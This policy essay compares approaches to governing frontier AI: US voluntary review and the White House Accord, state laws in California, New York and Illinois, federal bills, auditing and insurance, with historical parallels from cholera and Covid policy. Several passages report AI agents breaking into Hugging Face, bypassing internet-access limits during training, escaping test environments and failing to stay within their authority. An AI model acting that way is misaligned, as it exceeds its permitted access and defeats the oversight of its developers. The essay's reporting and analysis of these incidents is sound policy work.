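Developers are supposed to submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch. Officials from several agencies then review it in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and the company's own employees may make only limited use of the model during the review. This limit could reduce the danger of internal use before release, which many earlier proposals overlooked. But the review starts too late to catch problems during training.

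Smaller developers complained that only a handful of companies had taken part in the discussions. They fear that customers will prefer models the government has reviewed, which would favour the large companies that sell closed models. Developers who publish their weights don't know whether they may submit a model. Excluding open-weight models could spare these developers a month's delay, but it would also leave out the Chinese models that most worry the US government, such as those from Alibaba and DeepSeek.

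Other critics disagree about what is wrong with the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group that wants enforceable rules, objected that rules to protect the public can't work if only technology companies know what they are. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favours free markets, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to do the work so that people can question it. The government can reasonably hide the test questions, since a developer could train a model to pass them and an attacker could learn from them what the model can do. But this doesn't explain why the definition of a covered model has to be secret.

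It is also unclear how free companies are to refuse. A developer that refuses a review breaks no law, so the framework is still voluntary. But the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) thinks the threat of sudden export controls makes refusal risky, and notes reports that OpenAI staggered the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used export law to cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models, although the company had given officials a preview. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggests that the framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight.

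### The White House Accord of 29 September

At the end of September Trump and six technology executives signed a broader agreement. Some reports call it the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" and others the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". According to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs Super Intelligence safety accord with tech CEOs*, Trump used the first name when he posted the document online, and the second is its title.

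Mark Zuckerberg signed the accord for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Greg Brockman for OpenAI. The chief executives of Google, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia also signed. Amazon and Microsoft, which had joined the 2023 commitments, did not. The text is two pages long, including one page for signatures, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

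The companies made four commitments and met officials on 3 December to set dates for them. The table combines the text of the commitments quoted in The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* with the dates in a White House statement reported by CNA (2026).

| What each company promised | What it should do by when |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
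| An internal team to check that the controls work and that problems are fixed | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the controls | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent committee of the board to receive reports and make sure problems are fixed | "Aim" to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

Zuckerberg called the Accord "a significant positive step" that should give people more confidence in the technology (The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026)). Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed it as a path towards self-regulation but thought it left important questions unanswered. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the commitments into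 law. Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty. Even after the December meeting, a report carried in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) described it as "nonbinding".

The outside auditor is the main improvement on earlier promises. In 2023 the companies agreed to let independent experts test their models, and the Accord adds a regular check on how each company manages its models. But the auditor assesses only whether controls operate "as intended", and the company decides what the controls are meant to achieve. In the chemical industry, outside certification of that kind had no discernible average effect on pollution. The four commitments also don't require a company to publish the auditor's findings or to stop work on a model that proves too dangerous, which the Seoul signatories had promised to do.

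On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Clayton. Its vice chairs are Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defence; Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office; and Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission. Its charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. As Gold reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026), the task force asked the president's science advisers to assess risks to cybersecurity and infrastructure, biological risks, and how well companies control their models.

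The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a working group on the Accord, and Michael is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The leaders warned companies that late reports and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", but did not say what would happen to a company that ignored them. Ferguson's agency may be best placed to respond, since it can act against businesses that deceive consumers. It might then punish a company for falsely advertising audited safety controls, but not for lacking them.

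In January, anyone will be able to check whether a company has named an auditor. The minimum standards will be harder to judge because the companies are setting their own.

### Britain and Japan

Britain relies on developers to cooperate with the AI Security Institute, a government research body. The government founded it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it in February 2025. At the Bletchley Park summit, leading developers agreed that governments should be able to test their models before release, but the institute has no legal power to demand access. In April 2024 Politico reported that most of these developers had not yet given the institute access.

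Access improved later that year, when the institute and its American counterpart tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. In September 2026 the institute published results from testing a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the safeguards against hacking switched off. Companies have a reason to help because the institute's specialists may find faults that their own staff missed. But they can also decline, and Google gave the institute Gemini 2.5 Pro only after it had gone on sale.

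The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to put binding rules on the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The government's AI update of September 2026 listed no bill to do this. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for comprehensive AI legislation and a single regulator.

Japan has passed a law but kept the voluntary approach. Its AI Promotion Act, adopted in May 2025 and fully in force since that September, mainly encourages research and use. It set up a national headquarters for AI policy, led by the prime minister. Businesses must try to cooperate with government measures. If AI violates people's rights, the government can study the case and give the company guidance, but the Act contains no fines. A Japanese developer that ignores the guidance risks its reputation and its relations with officials. Officials can also still use older laws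 on privacy, copyright and crime.

### When companies held back a model

The main criticism of voluntary commitments is that companies set their own standards and then judge whether they have met them. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares six ways of governing AI, including the EU AI Act and the FDA's rules for medical devices. He considers voluntary commitments the weakest design of the six, although in practice they govern the most capable systems. Rost made all the ratings himself and asks others to check them.

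Companies have nevertheless restrained themselves at the expense of sales. In April 2026 Anthropic decided that Mythos was too dangerous for the public and gave it only to a few dozen security firms, technology companies and the US government, under a programme called Project Glasswing. This is the best evidence for the voluntary approach, because no law required Anthropic to limit sales of its strongest product.

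After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI announced in August that it had paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August. In September, after an agent in training bypassed limits on its internet access, the company paused other training and tool-using work on its most capable models. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authority in internal tests. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer, and Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

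AI companies' promises are more than public relations, because the companies have given up sales in a way that tobacco companies never did. But OpenAI paused training after incidents that its safeguards had failed to prevent, and it decided for itself when it was safe to resume. Members of Congress were also proposing shutdown powers and bans at the time, so the promises may not be the only reason for the pauses. The public record probably makes the companies look more cautious than they are, because they have good reason to announce a delay and little reason to mention a model they released despite doubts.

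Anthropic considered the safeguards on the public version of Mythos adequate, but the government overruled that judgement within three days through the export-control order of June 2026.

In his September essay, Amodei called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace, and for governments to cooperate internationally. Anthropic immediately committed to bringing in outside evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same, but neither company promised to slow down alone.

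## Laws that hold companies to their own safety plans

A company can withdraw an offer to admit outside evaluators as easily as Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause. Supporters of a fourth position, which combines the three models, want the law to make such promises binding. They accept that officials don't yet know enough to write detailed rules for frontier AI, that individuals can rarely enforce rights against a danger to everyone, and that companies abandon promises that become expensive. They would therefore let each company write its own safety rules and have the state punish it for breaking them.

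*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Scott Singer and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends California's law holding companies to their own safety plans as a way to ease the evidence dilemma. Companies disclose how they manage risks, officials check their claims, and legislators use what they learn to write better rules. The slogan "trust but verify" comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned from academic experts.

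### From persuasion to punishment

*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite, sets out the theory behind these laws. They argued that a regulator who punishes every fault makes well-meaning companies defensive, so they hide problems and quarrel over the wording of rules, but that companies that care only about profit will exploit a regulator who only persuades. They advised regulators to begin with persuasion, escalate when a company fails to cooperate, and ease off when it reforms.

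They drew the possible responses as a pyramid. Most cases end at the base, with advice. Above that come warning letters, fines, criminal charges, suspension of a licence and finally its loss. Companies listen to advice because they know what may follow. The intermediate steps matter too, since a company can ignore a trivial fine and may not believe officials would close it down.

This approach depends on the regulator dealing with companies repeatedly and learning from small breaches which ones to trust. If a company's model helps someone release a pathogen, the regulator may not have time to try persuasion again. Ayres and Braithwaite preferred to start with persuasion but did not insist on it, so a regulator could go straight to the top of the pyramid in an emergency, but only if the law has given it the power to do so.

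### How a safety plan becomes enforceable

Braithwaite proposed enforced self-regulation in 1982 for industries in which a single set of rules would fit badly. In coal mining, for example, the rock differs from mine to mine, so American law requires the operator of each underground coal mine to write its own plan for supporting the roof. A federal agency must approve the plan, inspectors check the mine against it, and the operator can be fined for departing from it.

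A full version for frontier AI would have six steps:

1. The company writes a safety framework that names the severe risks it will test for and what it will do if a model reaches a risk threshold.
2. It publishes the framework, leaving out trade secrets and details that would help an attacker.
3. It follows the framework when it develops and releases models, and publishes a report on each new one.
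4. It reports serious incidents to the state by a fixed deadline.
5. An outside auditor compares what the company did with what it wrote.
6. The state can fine the company for breaking its own rules, lying about them or hiding an incident.

Suppose a company promises in writing not to release a model that could help novices make biological weapons until it has installed filters. If the promise is voluntary, the only penalty for breaking it is damage to the company's reputation. Under enforced self-regulation, breaking it is also illegal.

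In Braithwaite's original design, as in the coal mines, the state had to approve the company's rules before they took effect. American state laws on frontier AI omit that step. A developer must publish a plan and follow it, but no official decides whether the plan is good enough.

### California, New York and Illinois

California passed the first of three such laws, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois with SB 315.

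| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025; final version March 2026 | July 2026 |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Same | Same |
| Main duties | Safety framework, reports on new models, incident reports | Same, plus registration with the state | Same as California, plus a yearly outside audit of large developers |
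| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Audits begin in 2028 |

Any developer whose models are available to people in these states must comply, wherever it is based. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* says that only a handful of models exceed the threshold today, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

California places the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), these developers must review their frameworks every year and, every three months, send the state's emergency office a summary of the risks from using their own models internally. The summaries are confidential, but they give officials some information about models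 that the public cannot yet buy. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. The attorney general can sue a company that breaks these rules, and an employee can sue over retaliation for reporting a danger, but the Act gives the public no right to sue over a breach.

The bill became weaker on its way through the legislature. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and excused false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. They also made some kinds of incident reportable only if they cause harm. The theft of a model's weights, for example, is reportable only if it leads to death or injury, although by then the thief may have been using the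 model for months.

New York's bill changed in much the same way. The final version dropped a requirement for an outside review of each safety plan, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* reports that the maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. In return, New York gained a specialist office within its Department of Financial Services. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, note that the office can make rules, which may let it tighten some requirements without a new vote. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, call the remaining differences between the two laws minor but meaningful.

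Illinois then required AI companies to have an independent third party audit their safety practices, a requirement New York had dropped. Dunne (2026) points out in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* that no other American jurisdiction required this. The Illinois House passed the bill unanimously, and OpenAI endorsed it.

John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, compares the three laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). He calls compulsory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that California's law provides no systematic way to check whether companies comply, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It quotes Governor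 Gavin Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

Bailey is right that a duty to publish is a sensible first step, but ARI's complaint shows that California has built little of the enforcement pyramid. A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company in the top tier, and a far smaller share for the leading companies. The fine is the heaviest sanction in SB 53, which gives state officials no power to suspend a model.

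California has since begun to set up independent checks on AI. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* describes two bills that Newsom signed in September 2026. SB 813 requires a state agency to designate "independent verification organizations" by January 2028 to assess the risks of new frontier models. AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors by January 2029 and is meant to stop unregistered firms from selling the audits it covers. Neither bill includes the shutdown requirement from an earlier bill that Newsom vetoed.

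### Whether federal law should override the states

The states passed these laws despite federal opposition. The Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI laws by 99 votes to 1 in summer 2025. That December, President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that were more than "minimally burdensome", and threatened to withhold broadband funding from states that passed them. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump tried to block states from regulating AI* (2026) reported that six months later the White House had given no sign of suing a state or withholding funds.

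The order may still have discouraged some legislatures. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) counts 109 new state AI laws by 1 July, down from 121 by the same date a year earlier. The number of states passing them fell more sharply, from 39 to 29.

Supporters of a federal override say that a company can't sensibly build a different model for each state, so the strictest state's rules end up applying nationwide. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, said that about 1,200 state bills showed "50 states going in 50 different directions". In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londono (2026) also calls a patchwork of state rules costly, confusing and self-defeating.

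Most of those bills never became law. Commonplace's *The Patchwork Myth* cites an Institute for Family Studies survey that found states enacted 276 AI laws from 2023 to 2025, only 33 of which regulated how private businesses develop or use AI. States have mostly copied one another on frontier safety. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks and lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

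This agreement among the states makes a national law easier to write, but it also weakens the case that companies urgently need one. It is harder to settle whether states could still add their own requirements. Illinois, for example, required audits less than a year after California passed a law without them. If a federal law prevented such additions, only Congress could fix its weaknesses, and Congress has so far passed no general law on frontier AI. Overriding state laws is therefore easier to defend if the federal duties are at least as strong and already in force.

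### Four federal proposals

The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed proposal. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, and it went to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It will lapse unless it passes before the new Congress meets in January 2027.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes a bill with three tiers of requirements. Every developer of a model above 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical incidents, including any theft of weights. Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for a yearly audit. The largest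 developers, with revenue above $5 billion and $10 billion of such spending, would also be assessed continuously by a licensed verifier.

Using spending as well as computation partly follows Ball and Ramakrishnan's advice in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They argue that the law should cover large developers instead of particular models, because a system's dangers increasingly come from the software around a model and the computing power used to run it. American law already regulates banks and insurers as companies, since their products change quickly. The drawback is that a small company could one day build something dangerous, as the legislature acknowledges in its findings in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025).

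Under the bill, an auditor would check whether the company did what its framework said. A verifier would also judge whether the framework, if followed, makes the remaining risk acceptable. The bill defines risk as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The verifier's judgment would partly make up for the missing approval step, but it would require the estimates of risk that Carpenter and Ezell found lacking.

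Emergency orders are the bill's most severe enforcement tool. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. A verifier who found such a risk imminent would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and PolicyRisk's *HR9925* adds that wilful violators could face up to ten years in prison.

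No other federal official could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The government could therefore no longer use export law for that purpose, as it arguably did against Anthropic in June. Unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, the bill would let officials act before anyone was hurt. But *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong forum post that mostly welcomes the bill, notes that the emergency power covers only very large risks, while the reporting duties would reveal many smaller incidents. Officials would have to rely on fines for those.

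The other three proposals give the government less detailed powers, or weaker ones.

| Proposal | Who would check companies | What could hold back a model | Override of state law |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Yearly auditors; licensed verifiers for the largest | The commerce secretary's order, for up to 90 days at a time | Yes, on transparency, audits and incident reports |
| Cantwell's framework | Government and independent testers; independent auditors | An audit against federal standards before release | Not among its six points |
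| OpenAI's blueprint | Federal testers; yearly auditors | Only the developer's own decision | Yes, on frontier safety |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | A federal judge's order | Yes, on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports |

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published her framework on 7 October. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal research agency, would write safety standards for systems capable of catastrophic harm. Auditors would check that developers met them before release. Of the four proposals, hers takes the most from rights-based regulation, because people could challenge decisions that AI influenced in areas such as employment, health care and credit. It is also the closest to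 ordinary command, because the state would write the standards.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls its approach "reverse federalism", in which Congress would adopt the states' common rules and then bar the states from regulating the same risks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small federal testing body, would examine the most capable models before release and could recommend safeguards, but it could not block a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded, and journalists and courts could use this record if the model later caused harm.

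Anthropic privately circulated its own draft bill among members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that, under the draft, the government could stop a model only if officials could foresee it soon causing over $1 billion of damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Even then, only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington.

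The damage threshold is nearly the same as the FRONTIER Act's, so the main difference is whether a judge rules before or after the model goes offline. Anthropic has an obvious interest in which comes first, because officials made it switch off two models that summer. A judge can issue an emergency order within hours, so the delay might be short. But the department would have to convince a judge with no technical training before the danger was evident, using evidence that may come largely from the company. Baker Botts observes that no incident disclosed so far has caused harm on the scale of the threshold. The draft covers future risk, so this record doesn't show that the threshold is too high, but a judge may well find it persuasive.

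### Private regulators and compulsory insurance

Some proposals would hand most of the checking to private bodies. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes a market for regulation. The government would set the results it wanted, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to hire one of these regulators, which would compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government would withdraw the licence of any regulator whose clients fell short of the required results.

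SB 813 borrows part of this idea. An early version would also have given developers certified by such a body a defence against some lawsuits. That would have rewarded developers for joining, but it could have weakened injured people's claims. Competition between regulators is also risky because developers may prefer the most lenient one. The government can correct this if it can see bad results, but if a catastrophe is expected at most once in decades, a lax regulator and a careful one would have the same clean record until it happened.

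Another model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that most American stockbroking firms must join. It writes rules, inspects its members and can fine or expel them, while a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, must approve most of its rules. An AI version could pay industry salaries and change its tests quickly. But FINRA has missed serious wrongdoing. A 2009 review by its own board found that it had received credible warnings about Allen Stanford, who ran a fraud worth billions of dollars, years before the authorities stopped him. FINRA can also expel a firm without much loss because it has thousands of members, whereas an AI body with half a dozen large members would depend on each of them for money and expertise.

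Compulsory insurance would give companies a financial incentive to be careful, since insurers that have to cover the damage have reason to inspect their customers and charge careless ones more. The Hartford Steam Boiler company began insuring American boilers in 1866 and sent engineers to examine them. Boilers, though, exploded often enough for insurers to learn which precautions worked. In 1957 Congress required nuclear reactor owners to buy private insurance, and the owners now share further costs after an accident, with their total liability capped at roughly $16 billion. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes combining compulsory insurance with heavy damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been disasters. Companies would then pay for the risk of catastrophes large enough to bankrupt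 them, although courts would have to estimate how close each accident had come to disaster.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

All these arrangements depend on checkers who are willing to report bad results. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a field experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. Under this system, auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For about half the plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants then cut their pollution.

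Anthropic's draft would let companies pay their evaluators directly, as long as the fee did not depend on the result, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. That rule would not have been enough in Gujarat, where the harm came from auditors hoping to be hired again. Londono praises the White House Accord for letting companies choose auditors without a government license, which avoids licensing delays. The Gujarat results suggest that this free choice is the risk. The FRONTIER Act would license verifiers and have a congressional watchdog report every year on their independence, but developers would still choose among them.

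Assigning auditors at random requires enough qualified auditors. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion newsletter, warns that if only a few firms qualify, the wait for an appointment could work like a ban on new competitors. The same specialists move between companies, research institutes and government. Since contributing to *Trust but Verify*, one writer has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. These moves show how small the pool of specialists is, but they aren't evidence that the report is biased.

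To counter regulatory capture, Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving public-interest groups the same information as the regulator and a right to take part in enforcement. The FRONTIER Act would take a small step towards this by making redacted audits public and letting state attorneys general enforce many of its duties, but citizens and campaign groups could not enforce them.

### Weak plans and rules written by the companies

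An honest audit is of limited use if a company's safety plan requires little. Stelling and colleagues gave companies' frameworks low marks in 2025, and a law enforcing those frameworks would not have required anything they left out. Such a law might even discourage better frameworks, since vague promises are less likely than precise ones to lead to fines. California also lets a company change its framework if it discloses major changes within 30 days, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead*. A developer could therefore drop a commitment to pause without breaking the law.

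Defenders reply that publication lets customers, researchers and legislators compare plans, and that a company will find it embarrassing to promise less than its rivals. Minimum standards would address the problem more directly. ARI (2026) proposes that the federal government apply them to every covered developer's framework, and the FRONTIER Act would give officials 180 days to write some. It is already practical to require developers to test whether their models help with biological weapons and to have an outsider repeat the tests. Setting a limit on how much help is acceptable would require agreed measurements, which approval regulation also lacks.

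Critics are also suspicious because the companies are helping to write the law. *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?*, a blog post from September 2026, argues that audits and compliance departments favour the developers that can afford them. It adds that the new proposals don't address the faulty test environments that let OpenAI's agents escape that July. The first criticism applies less to the FRONTIER Act, whose most expensive duties start at $1 billion of development spending. The second is stronger, although minimum standards could cover how companies contain models during tests. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, has said outside audits alone are not enough and wants compulsory government review of the most advanced models.

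A rule that industry supports can still be good, since companies know where their own risks lie and OpenAI endorsed the Illinois audits. What each company asked for is more informative than whether it supported a rule. OpenAI's blueprint would let a developer release a model without penalty if federal testers missed their deadline, even if a shortage of staff or computers caused the delay. The drug law of 1938 also set a deadline, but the FDA could at least object before that deadline passed.

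## Why governments choose different models

California requires AI companies to follow their own safety plans, China tests chatbots before launch, and Japan issues guidance that carries no fines, although all three deal with much the same technology. One explanation is political tradition, which would lead a government to regulate AI as it regulates everything else. Another is circumstance, such as whether a danger has already struck, what other countries have tried, and who would lose money from a rule. Historians of medicine have debated these explanations since 1948, mainly by studying how governments responded to cholera.

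### Ackerknecht's theory of quarantine

Cholera can kill a healthy adult within a day. It spread from India through Russia and reached western Europe in 1831, when nobody knew its cause. Some doctors thought it passed from person to person, which called for quarantine. That meant stopping ships and travellers, posting soldiers around infected towns and isolating the sick. Others blamed foul air from filth and stagnant water, and wanted drains, clean streets and better housing.

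The medical historian Erwin Ackerknecht argued in 1948 that politics had decided whether governments fought disease with quarantine or sanitation. The scientific evidence was about equal on both sides, so governments could choose the theory that suited them. Absolute monarchies were used to putting the state's interests above the individual's, so they favoured quarantine. Liberal governments disliked restricting people's movements, and their merchants lost money whenever a ship sat idle in port, so they preferred to clean their cities.

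Baldwin, in *Contagion and the State in Europe* (1999), accepts later historians' criticism that this division was too neat. Many doctors believed that cholera could arise from filth and then spread between people. Cleaning a city also required compulsion, mainly of property owners, such as landlords who had to pay for drains. Ackerknecht's two kinds of government may therefore have differed more in whom they coerced than in how much they coerced.

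### Cholera in the 1830s

Baldwin compares Britain, France, Germany and Sweden between 1830 and 1930. He thinks Ackerknecht was right to look for a link between politics and disease prevention, but argues that prevention often shaped politics. A country's place on the route of an epidemic determined how much warning it had, and so how much it could learn from its neighbours' mistakes. Governments then made a habit of measures they had first adopted in response to disease.

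Prussia's response to the first European cholera epidemic offers a test. The country lay directly in the epidemic's path, and its government posted soldiers along the eastern border, quarantined travellers and isolated the sick. Trade suffered, people rioted, and cholera still reached Berlin in the late summer of 1831. Prussia gave up most of these measures within months.

France, Sweden and Britain could watch this happen before they had cases of their own. Britain quarantined ships from the Baltic, and in October 1831 its board of health proposed using troops or police to cut off infected towns, but a new board soon dropped the idea. When cholera broke out in Sunderland that autumn, local shipowners and coal merchants publicly denied that it was the dangerous Asian kind, because quarantine would have stopped their trade.

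Ackerknecht's theory and geography could both explain why the autocracies were strictest in the epidemic and Britain was mildest, since cholera came from the east, where the autocracies were. Changes over time are more informative. Prussia remained just as autocratic after relaxing its quarantine, and Britain was no less liberal in the weeks when its officials were considering cordons. Experience explains both changes better than ideology does. The Sunderland merchants, though, behaved as the commercial part of Ackerknecht's theory would predict.

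The evidence against political tradition as the explanation is stronger later in the century. In 1884 Robert Koch announced that he had found the bacterium that causes cholera. Governments remained divided afterward, and some had changed sides, although they should have moved closer together if politics had mattered only because the science was evenly balanced. Republican France wanted strict quarantine in the Middle East to stop cholera spreading from Asia, while imperial Germany joined liberal Britain in opposing it. France had busy Mediterranean ports near the route, and British companies owned most of the ships that used the Suez Canal, so location and trade explain these positions better than ideology does.

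Trade could also lead governments to resist both quarantine and sanitary works. Merchants largely governed Hamburg, a port city with considerable independence inside the German Empire. They put off filtering the water supply, and when cholera arrived in 1892 officials delayed announcing it, knowing that other ports would turn Hamburg's ships away. About 8,600 people died. Neighbouring Altona, under Prussian rule, drew its water from the same river downstream of Hamburg's sewage but filtered it, and had far fewer deaths. Ackerknecht thought liberals preferred sanitary works to quarantine, so he would have expected Hamburg's merchants to resist quarantine but not to neglect sanitary works.

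Baldwin's bolder claim, that health policy shaped political culture, is harder to prove. British officials who had learned to manage without cordons may well have struggled more to justify compulsion against smallpox and syphilis. But Europe also went through wars, industrialisation and the spread of voting rights in those hundred years, and four countries are too few to separate the effects of these changes from those of health policy.

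### Coercion by democracies against AIDS and Covid-19

Democracies responded to AIDS in different ways. Sweden put HIV under its venereal disease law in 1985, which let courts confine infected people who kept putting others at risk, and it closed gay saunas in 1987. The United States barred most infected foreigners from 1987 until 2010. Britain and the Netherlands relied mainly on education and medical care. West Germany's federal government also chose education, but the state of Bavaria required prostitutes and some foreigners to be tested for HIV. The type of government did matter at the extreme, since the harshest policies were in authoritarian countries such as Cuba, which put infected people in sanatoria.

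In *Disease and Democracy* (2005), Baldwin traced these differences to inherited practices. Sweden had long compelled people with syphilis to accept treatment, while Britain already had voluntary clinics. This explanation also relies on tradition, but the tradition of health officials and their laws rather than a nation's general beliefs about liberty. Two equally liberal countries can therefore inherit different methods.

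Neither kind of tradition explains countries' responses to Covid-19 well. China sealed off Wuhan for 76 days in 2020, but France also fined people who left home without a signed form, and Australia stopped its citizens from going abroad without permission. Japan asked people to stay at home and did not punish those who refused. Authoritarian Belarus imposed hardly any restrictions. Sweden, which had coerced people with HIV, kept its primary schools and restaurants open and relied largely on advice.

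Baldwin's *Fighting the First Wave* (2021) puts more weight on which powers governments had and how willingly people would follow a request. Swedish law let officials isolate an infectious person but not shut down a city, and the government expected most people to follow advice. After a 2015 outbreak of MERS, a disease related to COVID-19, South Korea gave officials power to trace infected people through phone and bank-card records, and in 2020 it used that power instead of a national lockdown. The order in which epidemics arrived mattered, much as it had in the 1830s. But Sweden reversed its earlier approach, which shows that a country's past policy can be a poor guide to its next one.

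### Bradford's ideologies and Huq's interests

Bradford explains technology policy much as Ackerknecht explained quarantine, arguing that the United States, China and the European Union regulate differently because they have "diverging economic theories, political ideologies, and cultural identities". She also expects scandals to discredit the American approach and draw other democracies, perhaps including the United States, towards Europe's.

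Huq replies in *The Geopolitics of Digital Regulation*, a 2025 review of her book and two others, that governments often don't act on the ideas they profess. American politicians praise free markets, but military spending helped create Silicon Valley, and the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 offered about $39 billion in incentives to make computer chips in the United States. American officials also use the country's position in global communications and finance against its rivals. The EU praises rights, but five years after its privacy law took effect, national authorities had left about 85 per cent of complaints undecided, by one campaign group's count.

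Huq thinks rules mainly reflect the interests of officials and technology executives, within limits set by rivalry between states. In the United States the two groups depend on each other, since companies receive public money and the government gains surveillance and influence abroad. He expects it to regulate its technology companies only as far as the government can overcome their resistance. The EU can regulate strictly with little political opposition because it has few large technology companies. In China the Communist Party controls the companies, and they have little influence over it. Huq thinks ideology matters more there, since the party had built a large system for watching its citizens long before it had digital tools.

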